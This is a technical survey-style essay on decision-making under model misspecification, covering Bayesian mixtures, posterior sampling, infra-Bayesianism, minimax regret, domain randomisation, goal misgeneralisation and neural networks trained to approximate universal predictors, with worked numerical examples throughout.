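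To be able to rely on mixtures, Ryabko accepts a loss that never vanishes. Suppose a forecaster knows that every second symbol of a binary sequence is a 1 and knows nothing about the rest. The safe class contains all sequences that fit this description, and a good prior treats the unknown symbols as fair coin flips. The forecaster then loses half a bit per symbol, however much data it collects. A narrower class, in which a small Markov chain produces the unknown symbols, could give a smaller loss but may not contain the source. In the extreme case, the class contains all sequences, and the best guarantee comes from giving every symbol equal probability, which requires no learning.

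### Good forecasts and bad choices

Accurate forecasts don't ensure that an agent chooses well. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and another gives the same reward with probability 0.9. Both of the agent's models are right about the first lever, but they assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 to the second. The agent therefore always pulls the first lever. Its forecasts for that lever are correct, but it gets 0.4 less reward per pull, on average, than it would from the second. Posterior sampling would not help, because the first lever is the better choice under both models.

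The agent also lacks an equivalent of the log(1/w) bound, because it sees only the results of its own actions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) discusses bandit guarantees that make no assumption about rewards and compare the learner with the best policy in a class. Their regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of policies. A class with a million times as many policies therefore has a bound 1,000 times as large, while a forecaster with equal weights would lose at most 20 more bits.

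A policy with low regret in every environment of a class can still have high regret outside it. For example, suppose an agent's class contains only environments where the observations are independent flips of some coin. One of its actions wastes a unit of reward, and its policy is to take this action for as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Coin flips are unlikely to follow this pattern for long, so in any environment of the class the policy wastes at most about 2.2 units on average over its whole lifetime. In an environment outside the class where the observations always follow the pattern, it wastes a unit at every step.

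### Posterior sampling with two wrong models

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses posterior sampling in a small bandit when all the agent's models may be wrong. The bandit has two levers, each with normally distributed rewards around a fixed average. The agent has two models, each of which specifies an average reward for each lever and therefore which lever to pull.

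If both models recommend the same lever, the agent never tries the other. The interesting case is when model 1 recommends lever 1 and model 2 recommends lever 2. Each pull then shifts weight, on average, towards the model whose prediction for that lever is closer to the lever's true average. (For other distributions, KL divergence measures closeness.) There are three possibilities:

- **Self-confirming.** Each model fits better on the lever it recommends. Whichever gains an early lead leads the agent to collect data that support it, so the agent eventually settles on one lever forever. Chance and the starting weights decide which.
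- **Uniform dominance.** One model fits better on both levers. Its weight goes to 1.
- **Self-defeating.** Each model fits worse on the lever it recommends. As a model gains weight, the agent collects more data against it, so the weights keep fluctuating and the agent keeps switching.

For example, suppose model 1 predicts averages of 1 for lever 1 and 0 for lever 2, and model 2 predicts the reverse. The result then depends on whether each lever's true average is above or below 0.5.

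| True averages of levers 1 and 2 | Long-run behaviour | Average regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Settles on either lever by chance | 0 or 0.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Settles on lever 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | Switches forever, with 80% of pulls on lever 1 | 0.06 |

The agent pulls lever 1 80% of the time because the shifts in weight between the models must balance out in the long run. On average, a pull of lever 1 gives a quarter as much evidence against model 1 as a pull of lever 2 gives against model 2, so the agent pulls lever 1 four times as often.

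In the realizable case, the expected gap of posterior sampling goes to zero because the true environment keeps some weight. When the true environment is not in the class, the agent can never draw it and may lose a fixed amount per pull forever. Uniform dominance can also be harmful. Dai and colleagues list the average regret in this case as zero, but this assumes that the dominating model recommends the better lever. Suppose the true averages are 0.5 and 0.6, model 1 predicts 0.6 and 0.5, and model 2 predicts 0.1 and 0.2. Model 1 is closer on both levers, yet it recommends the worse one.

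Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a monopolist who is wrong about how strongly demand responds to price. The firm settles on one price if it overestimates the response, but may switch prices forever if it underestimates it. For example, suppose that demand is 10.5 minus twice the price, plus noise, but the firm believes that it is either 8 minus the price or 6 minus the price, plus noise. Under the first model, the best price is 4, with predicted sales of 4. The second model predicts sales of 2 at that price. Actual sales average 2.5, which favours the second model. Under that model, the best price is 3, with predicted sales of 3. Actual sales at that price average 4.5, close to the 5 that the first model predicts, which favours the first model again. The firm charges each price half of the time and earns 11.75 per period on average, when it could earn 13.5 by always charging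 3.

With more than two models, the agent can keep them all only if some set of positive weights makes the average shifts cancel out. Even then, random fluctuations may drive some models' weights to zero, and the same analysis then applies to the models that remain. Dai and colleagues find that the conditions for keeping every model become harder to meet as the number of models grows, so an agent with a large class should usually end up with one model or a few.

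They also argue that the three patterns depend on how the models fit the levers and don't require posterior sampling, as long as the agent's rule gives every action some probability. The mixture policy generally doesn't randomise, so this argument doesn't cover it. But an agent can switch endlessly without randomising. Dai and colleagues credit Nyarko (1991) with describing a monopolist whose model of demand is wrong and whose beliefs cycle forever.

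### Agents that are part of their world

Some agents cannot avoid the non-realizable case just by adding more environments to the class. An agent in the real world is part of that world, so a complete model of that world would have to include the agent and the model it is using.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make the difference in size precise. They consider environments such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells whose simple local rules can carry out any computation. An agent in such an environment is a finite region of the grid that takes inputs from its surroundings and returns outputs. They prove that the agent faces a partially observable process with infinitely many states, so the environment always exceeds the agent's capacity, however much memory the agent has.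 They conclude that such an agent should keep adapting for as long as it runs. (They judge it by how much it continues to learn about its own future behaviour, and not by reward.)

Other agents cause a similar problem. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself, so if Bob uses one, Alice may face an opponent she did not consider possible. AIXI has this problem with a copy of itself, because its class contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it.

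*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers one solution, which is to replace environments with universes. A universe is a rule that gives the probability of the agent's own next action as well as its next percept, so the agent also predicts itself. The class contains all computable universes and also programs that consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that AIQI's guarantee relied on. The oracle makes the class wide enough to include universes in which several such agents predict one another. The true universe is then in the class, and the agents' predictions converge to the truth.

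Because these agents predict themselves, their own choices can be evidence about what others will choose. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. An agent that expects the other to choose as it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The universal prior gives more weight to such expectations, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

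The guarantee for behaviour is weaker than the one for predictions. The agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. An agent may still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes, as AIXI may. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge the progress with reflective oracles but consider the grain of truth problem open.

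### Infra-Bayesianism

Instead of trying to fit the whole world into the class, an agent can work with hypotheses that describe only part of it. This is the approach of infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. Each hypothesis H is a set of environments. It might say that a lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that this probability may change from pull to pull in any way at all. The value of a policy under H is its value in the worst environment of the set:

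V(π, H) = min V(π, ν), over the environments ν in H

The agent can still give weights to its hypotheses and choose the policy that maximises the weighted average Σ w(H) · V(π, H). If each hypothesis contains a single environment, this is the ordinary mixture policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes two kinds of uncertainty in this approach. The weights represent uncertainty that the agent can average over. The environments within a hypothesis have no weights, because the agent has no grounds for choosing any. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

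Updating on evidence needs some care. Suppose a hypothesis contains two worlds, and in each a light comes on with probability one half. If it does, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.4 or make a bet. The bet gives a reward of 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. If the light stays off, the agent has no choice and gets 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2.

| Plan if the light comes on | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 | Worst case |
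|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the safe reward | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Before it sees the light, the agent plans to bet. If it then sees the light come on and discards the other possibility, the bet is worth 1 or 0, depending on the world, and the safe reward is worth 0.4 in both. The safe reward now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by recording, for each world, the value the plan would have earned if the light had stayed off. With 0.5 recorded for world 2, the comparison is the same as in the table, so the agent bets.

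Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for problems without states and with finitely many outcomes. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learning agents. The agent is designed to plan for the worst case, so this result mainly shows that the implementation works. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where the environment responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which holds a thousand dollars, untouched. The agent took the better option and left the second box.

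The theory's guarantees are about learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies bandits where each hypothesis assigns every lever a set of distributions. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis, then at each pull picks any distribution the hypothesis allows. Regret is the gap between the learner's reward and what a player who knew the hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. For a broad class of linear problems, this regret is of order √T after T pulls, which matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits, a special case.

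Kosoy's result did not include a fast algorithm, but Kosoy and Pathak provide one for a narrower case, where the average outcome obeys unknown linear equations that depend on the lever. The learner starts with an optimistically small set of outcomes that the adversary might produce. In a simple version, it pulls the lever with the best worst case in this set for n rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the set if the average falls outside it. It needs only about log n enlargements, so its regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and n = 10,000, each term is 10,000. A refined version achieves regret of order √T and still runs in polynomial time. But several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

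The learner does not have to identify the adversary's rule for choosing distributions, so that rule can be more complex than anything the learner could represent. However, the learner is no longer guaranteed the best attainable reward. Suppose the agent can pull either the lever that pays between 0.4 and 0.8 of the time or one that always pays 0.5. The second lever has the better worst case, so an agent that always pulls it has no regret by this definition. If the uncertain lever always pays 0.8 of the time, the agent earns 0.3 less per pull than the informed policy. A more precise hypothesis in the class, such as one that puts the uncertain lever between 0.7 and 0.9, would fix this, because the guarantee holds for every hypothesis that the true environment satisfies. The class must therefore still contain a hypothesis that is both true and reasonably precise.

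With good luck, an agent can also meet the guarantee without acting sensibly. Suppose a sensible action earns 0.1 per step, and the agent also receives a bonus between 0 and 0.9 that no hypothesis constrains. The guaranteed value is 0.1. If the bonus happens to be 0.9 every time, an agent that never takes the sensible action still earns far more than the guarantee requires.

Traps remain as dangerous as before, because a set can consist of a single environment, so the theory still has to cover the game with a trap. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open how to extend its bounds from bandits to environments with states, where an action can affect later rewards.

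## Optimising for the average or for the worst case

A mixture policy protects the agent in an environment only in proportion to that environment's weight. In the nineteen-step game of Left and Right, for example, an agent that gives B a weight of only 0.05 never looks, so it loses all 19 units of reward if it is in B. An agent could instead judge each policy by its result in the worst environment of the class, as an infra-Bayesian agent does within each of its hypotheses.

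### Maximin value and minimax regret

"Worst" can mean the environment where the policy earns least or the one where it loses most compared with the informed policy. This gives two criteria:

maximin value: choose the π that maximises min V(π, ν)

minimax regret: choose the π that minimises max R(π, ν)

The inner minimum in maximin and the inner maximum in minimax regret are both taken over the environments ν in the class. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) attribute maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage. They contrast both with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives all possibilities equal weight and maximises the average.

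In the ten-step game, looking first is the best policy by all three criteria. It earns 9 and has a regret of 1 in both A and B. At equal weights, looking first is the mixture policy, so no policy has an average regret below 1. The larger of a policy's two regrets is at least their average, so it can't be below 1 either. The same argument shows that no policy can guarantee more than 9.

The average and worst-case criteria can disagree when one environment offers little reward. Suppose the class also includes an environment Z, where Safe gives 0.1 per step, Left and Right give nothing, and Look shows "Z".

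| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in Z | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always Safe | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Maximin selects always playing Safe, which gives up 3 units in each of A and B to gain 0.1 in Z. Minimax regret still selects looking first, because no policy can lose much in Z. If Z gave no reward, every policy's lowest reward would be 0, so maximin would rank them all equally. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on regret for this reason.

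### Least favourable priors

Minimax regret is closely connected to mixtures, although its definition doesn't involve weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the choice of policy as a game against nature. Nature picks the prior weights to maximise the agent's average regret, and the agent picks a policy to minimise it. Neither sees the other's choice. A prior is least favourable if it maximises the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve under it.

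In the ten-step game, the mixture policy has the lowest possible average regret. This regret is 1 when the weight p on A is between 0.1 and 0.9, and less than 1 otherwise. Every prior with p in that range, including equal weights, is therefore least favourable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value, v, for finite sets of Markov decision processes with known rewards and a fixed length, if the agent may randomise. This means the highest average regret nature can force and the lowest worst-case regret the agent can guarantee both equal v. A minimax-regret policy has a regret of at most v in every environment, so its average regret under the least favourable prior is also at most v. No policy has an average lower than v under that prior, so the minimax-regret policy is a mixture policy for it. In these cases, an agent that wants worst-case protection can still plan with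 a mixture, but it must take the weights from the game against nature rather than from its beliefs.

The converse doesn't hold, because several policies may tie under a least favourable prior. At p = 0.9, always playing Left has the same average regret as looking first, but its regret in B is 10. If we remove Look and Safe from the game, the only least favourable prior is equal weights, where always Left and always Right tie. Each has a largest regret of 10, but choosing between them by coin toss at the start gives an expected regret of 5 in both environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with two random processes, where the minimax-regret policy had to randomise between policies that were each optimal for the worst prior. When they wrote, it was an open question whether the game still has a value for some continuous families of priors, such as those commonly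 used for unknown transition probabilities.

For an agent with no information about a two-lever bandit, a uniform prior is nearly the most cautious choice when the discount factor is 0.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues searched a standard family of priors and found that the worst one puts only slightly more weight than the uniform prior on payoff probabilities near 0 and 1. With more levers or a more patient agent, the worst prior puts more weight on middling probabilities and so moves away from the uniform one.

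They then compared minimax policies with policies optimal for a uniform prior. In each of five sets of 16 random five-step processes, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret. This mainly confirms that the computation worked, since the minimax policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition. A second experiment used an infinite class of processes with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, for which the algorithm could find only an approximate solution. They tested the policies under six priors, including one limited to deterministic processes and one consisting of a single standard exploration task. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across all six, but this might not hold under other priors.

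### Training across many simulators

Engineers who train a robot in simulation also have to choose between the average and the worst case. They don't know the exact friction or weight of the objects the robot will handle, so they often vary these settings at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. Each combination of settings is called a level. Training maximises the policy's average reward over the levels, so the distribution of levels acts as the prior. If the policy can use its whole history, the best result of training is therefore the mixture policy.

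Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of domain randomisation in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They model the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes and bound the gap between the trained policy's real-world reward and the best possible reward there. Under mild conditions, this gap is small without any real-world training. They also emphasise that the policy needs memory.

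Hutter's bound D/w shows why such guarantees are possible. If one of M equally likely simulators matches the real world, the policy that does best on average across the simulators has real-world regret at most M times the average regret of any reference policy. But a reference policy that does well in all the simulators usually has to learn as it acts, so the trained policy must be able to learn during an episode too.

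In one version of the game of Left and Right, the policy has no memory and can react only to its latest observation. After a look, it can play the rewarded side for one step, but then it no longer has a record of which side that was. If it looks at every second step, it earns 5 in ten steps, so it does better to play Safe throughout and earn 6. A policy with memory earns 9. Over 1,000 steps, playing Safe earns 600 and the policy with memory earns 999, so the loss from lacking memory grows in proportion to the length of the game.

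### Why a policy fitted to its training levels fails

Domain randomisation helps only if the training levels represent the situations in which the policy will later be used. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy can be optimal in every training level and still do badly in new levels from the same distribution.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In training, the robot sees the same few maps so often that it reads them perfectly, so the best policy there is to use the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

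The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But more than one way of reading maps fits the training maps, and the robot can't tell which is right for new ones. Ghosh and colleagues show that this turns the task into a partially observed one, which they call the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode takes place in an environment drawn from those consistent with the training data, and the agent doesn't know which. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in new levels equals its value in this process, so the best policy for new levels is the mixture policy under the weights that remain after training.

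These weights apply to possible rules for the whole family of levels. An average over the training levels alone is a different mixture. It gives the agent no reason to hedge, because the agent can recognise each level and has learned what to do there.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item in a picture and lost 1 point for each wrong guess, but it could keep guessing until it was right. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that always gave the same answer to the same picture, so it kept repeating a wrong first guess. Two simple changes improved the score on new pictures without affecting performance in training. One made the agent guess at random after a mistake, and the other made it work through the labels from the most to the least likely.

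Suppose an agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and may guess up to 100 times, losing one point for each wrong guess. Repeating the likeliest label loses 20 points on average, because the agent is wrong all 100 times in one case in five. Trying the labels in order of probability loses only 0.25 points on average. An agent without memory can't follow that order, but it can guess at random. Its best strategy is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's original probability, which loses about 1.3 points on average.

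The best policy may even take an action that isn't the best one in any possible environment, just as Look isn't the best action in A or B. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods for making a policy more random can do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation.

The LEEP algorithm approximates the mixture with four policies. Each trains on a different random sample of the training levels and is penalised for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP was tested on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher in new levels than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in three of four games and equalled it in the fourth, averaged over five runs. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO's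 score in new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble of policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

These results support hedging, but they provide less evidence about the exact mixture policy. Four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the data, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation of LEEP also assumes policies without memory, which can hedge by randomising but can't rule out possible environments during an episode.

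### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Instead of drawing levels at random, one can train a second network, the adversary, to choose levels that expose the policy's weaknesses. If the adversary is trained to minimise the policy's reward, as maximin suggests, it can build mazes with no route to the goal, and the policy learns nothing from them. Mazes with randomly placed walls tend to be too easy, because they rarely have the long corridors of a real maze.

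Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for regret. Their method, PAIRED, trains two agents and an adversary together. The adversary builds a maze, and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The adversary and the second agent learn to increase this difference, and the first agent learns to reduce it. In a maze without a solution, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't, so the mazes become harder as the first agent improves.

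PAIRED's first agent did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with domain randomisation or with a maximin adversary. Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, where no side can gain by changing its strategy, the adversary produces the levels with the highest true regret. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches one.

A further argument for minimax regret applies to tasks where an attempt either clearly succeeds or clearly fails. Suppose success earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on speed, and failure earns 0. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every solvable level. Its regret is at most 0.2 in any level, while a policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there. Minimax regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable level. Maximising the average may instead select a policy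 that fails in a few rare levels but succeeds slightly faster in many common ones.

### When the telling levels are rare

Rare levels matter most when only they reveal what the designer wants. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese gets nearly full reward in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, because the policy remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

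*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training to maximise average reward with training to minimise the largest regret in such cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce the policy that ignores the cheese. A policy within 0.01 of minimax regret loses at most 0.01 on average under any distribution of levels, including one made up entirely of levels that distinguish the goals.

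This differs from the conflict in the game of Left and Right, because the mouse can see the whole maze. One policy can be optimal in every maze at once, so exactly maximising the average would produce the right behaviour in every maze that occurs in training. The two criteria give different results only because real training is approximate. A policy whose average is ε below the optimum can lose up to ε/w in levels that make up a share w of the training set.

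Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games in which a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and a policy trained where keys are scarce may keep collecting keys it doesn't need. They varied how many training levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and then tested each policy on 256 new levels, nearly all of which distinguished the two.

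With domain randomisation, the policy pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until telling levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods keep a store of up to 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on those. All of these methods learned the right goal in the corner game when 1% of levels were telling, and some did so with a smaller percentage.

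The most robust method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels to create similar ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the highest possible score for each level, it was very robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was telling. At that rate, a training run in the corner game draws about 16 telling mazes out of 1.6 million. ACCEL could keep these mazes and create more like them by moving walls, while domain randomisation would use each one once. When there were no telling levels at all, ACCEL learned the right goal only if its changes could create some.

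### Estimating regret

Calculating regret requires knowing the highest possible score in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this score in the key game by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which is feasible only because the game is so small. Their estimate of regret, which can be used more widely, subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever reached there.

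This estimate is too low if the agent has never played the level well. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, while its true regret is about two chests. In the key game, telling levels have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score in them by chance. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. PAIRED has a similar weakness, because a level that neither agent can solve appears to have no regret even if a solution exists.

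The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to train (for example, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the corner game) because they need extra attempts to evaluate levels. They also rely on correct rewards in the distinguishing levels. If the designer's reward is wrong in rare situations, an adversary that seeks out those situations will reinforce the mistake.

### Caution over implausible environments

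Worst-case criteria give every environment in the class full influence, however unlikely it is. In the game with a trap, an agent that minimises its largest regret plays Safe even if it gives A a weight of 0.999999, while the mixture policy plays Left. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is a compromise, because it ignores the least likely environments when it computes the worst case.

The same problem arises in robust control, where planners often apply maximin to a set of possible transition probabilities. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the usual sets treat each state-action pair separately, so they can include transitions that would never occur. Suppose a delivery robot knows that exactly one of ten roads is blocked. A set built road by road also includes the case where all ten are blocked, so a maximin planner may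 not send the robot out at all.

Liu and Xu propose a smaller set for planners that know more about the environment's structure. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted averages of a few known patterns, and that only the weights vary. In an example with three states and two patterns, the possible distributions form a short line segment. The smallest set of the usual kind that contains this segment also includes many distributions outside it, and a planner using the larger set prepares for all of them.

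Minimax regret can also make the agent careless in some environments when it can't avoid a large regret in others. Suppose the first observation tells the agent whether it will play the ten-step game with Look or the ten-step game with a trap. In the game with a trap, every policy has a regret of at least 4 in one of the two environments. Always playing Safe has a regret of 4 in both games, so it is a minimax-regret policy. Looking first in the game with Look would reduce the regret there from 4 to 1 without any loss elsewhere, but the largest regret would still be 4, so minimax regret ranks the two policies equally.

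Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that their guarantee weakens by this sort of gap when the agent can't see which level it is in. Here the gap is 4 − 1 = 3, and always playing Safe earns 3 less than looking first. A mixture policy with a positive weight on every environment never wastes reward in this way, because it is Pareto optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining minimax regret, along the lines of 2024 work by Michael Beukman and colleagues, so that an agent that can't reduce its largest regret any further goes on to reduce its regret in the other levels.

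## Learned approximations to a mixture

An agent needs predictions it can compute, whether it plans for the average or the worst case, but no program can compute the universal mixture. Limiting the length and running time of programs, as AIXItl does, removes this obstacle in principle. But Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, point out that the broadest learning problems remain intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography hold. For example, a cipher can turn a short key into a long string that looks random. A short, fast program generates the string, but any efficient predictor that found the pattern would break the cipher.

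Any real agent therefore uses an approximation. One candidate is a neural network trained to predict sequences from many different sources.

### Why minimising log loss leads to the mixture

To train such a network, a designer repeatedly draws a source ν with probability w(ν), draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on that sequence. The designer never tells the network which source produced the sequence. A sequence x then turns up with probability Σ w(ν) · ν(x), which is ξ(x), so the training data are draws from the mixture. For any predictor ρ,

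expected log loss of ρ = entropy of ξ + KL divergence between ξ and ρ

The entropy is the mixture's own loss on these data. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ does. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is therefore the mixture, with the sources' shares of the training data as prior weights.

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1. Among sequences that begin with heads, the second flip is heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that has learned this frequency predicts heads with probability 0.82 after one head. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the first head raises the weight on the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.9. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts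 to a new sequence only through the flips it has received as input.

In practice, training does not reach the minimum loss. Let η be the remaining KL divergence, the number of bits by which the network's average loss per sequence exceeds the mixture's. It may come from too small a network, imperfect optimisation, too little data or limited memory. Suppose the first symbol of every sequence is a fair coin flip and the second repeats it. A network that forgets the first symbol then has an η of at least one bit, however long it trains.

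### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the universal mixture. A universal machine that runs random bits as programs outputs samples from that mixture. The mixture cannot be computed, but one can still sample from it, apart from the programs that run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited the length and running time of the programs. They proved that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the best predictor approaches a normalised version of the universal mixture. The network does too if it can represent the best predictor and training finds it, but they called these assumptions unrealistic.

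Their programs used a language with seven instructions and ran for up to 1,000 steps. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they drew programs from a skewed distribution that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They prove that, under mild conditions, skewing the distribution this way still gives a universal mixture, though for a different reference machine. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

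Since nobody can compute the universal mixture, the most informative test used simpler sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits. For these sources, an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched the algorithm's total loss, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

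On the random programs, every network's loss was below an upper bound on the universal mixture's loss, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this bound as loose. Transformers trained only on these programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The first test is good evidence that training can produce the predictions of a mixture over simple sources. But the scores are averages over 6,000 test sequences, and probably none of those came from a source that occurs once in a million.

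### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng calculated how badly a predictor with a small η can do in a single environment. For a predictor within η bits of the mixture and an environment of weight w,

total squared error ≤ 1.1 · (log(1/w) + η/w)

The first term also appears in the exact mixture's bound, and the second comes from the approximation. If w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and η = 0.01, the first term is 20 bits and the second is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or about 10,486. Before constants, the bound is therefore 20 bits for the exact mixture and about 10,500 for the approximate one.

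The second term is large because performance in rare environments has little effect on the training loss. About one training sequence in a million comes from this environment, so an extra loss of 10,486 bits on each such sequence raises the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that goes wrong after a rare prefix, an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. Suppose the class contains 1,048,576 equally weighted environments, each of which prints its own 20-bit code and then zeros forever. The mixture loses 20 bits on the code and nothing afterwards. Now suppose a predictor agrees with the mixture except after one particular code, where it treats the next 10,485 symbols as fair coin flips.

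Each altered forecast adds one bit of loss, but only when that code occurs, so η is 10,485/1,048,576, just under 0.01. In the environment with that code, the predictor makes all the altered forecasts, which add 10,485 bits to its loss. They also add 1/2 to its squared error at each altered step, or about 5,240 in total. In every other environment, the predictor does exactly as well as the mixture.

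For the universal mixture, the prefix must be chosen more carefully, because other environments may share it and raise its probability above the target's own weight. Li and Teng use prefixes that begin with an encoding of their length and continue with bits that no short program could produce. The mixture's probability for such a prefix is at most a constant times the weight of the environment that outputs the prefix followed by zeros. This gives infinitely many computable environments in which the error can reach the order of η · 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program.

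The predictor's total squared error, averaged over environments according to the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 · η, or about 0.007 for an η of 0.01. In the example, an error of 5,240 in one environment out of 1,048,576 adds 0.005 to the average. A benchmark that samples environments from the same distribution as the training data would therefore show almost no difference between this predictor and the mixture.

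A forecast's squared error can't exceed 2, so losses this large require thousands of steps. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, and say they checked and revised the proofs themselves.

### When the test environments have different weights

The average over the training prior and the single worst environment are two extremes. Li and Teng also cover the cases in between, where the environments occur with new weights w′ when the predictor is in use. If no new weight is more than C times the old one, the average squared error exceeds that of an exact mixture with the new weights by at most

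0.69 · (√(log C) + √(C · η))²

| Largest increase in any weight (C) | Bound on extra squared error at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 (same weights) | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 28 |
| 1,048,576 (one rare environment only) | 7,900 |

At C = 2, most of the bound comes from the first term, which alone gives 0.69 and would remain even if the network had learned the old mixture perfectly. The second term takes over once C is in the thousands. (The last row improves on the constant in the earlier bound, which gives about 11,500.)

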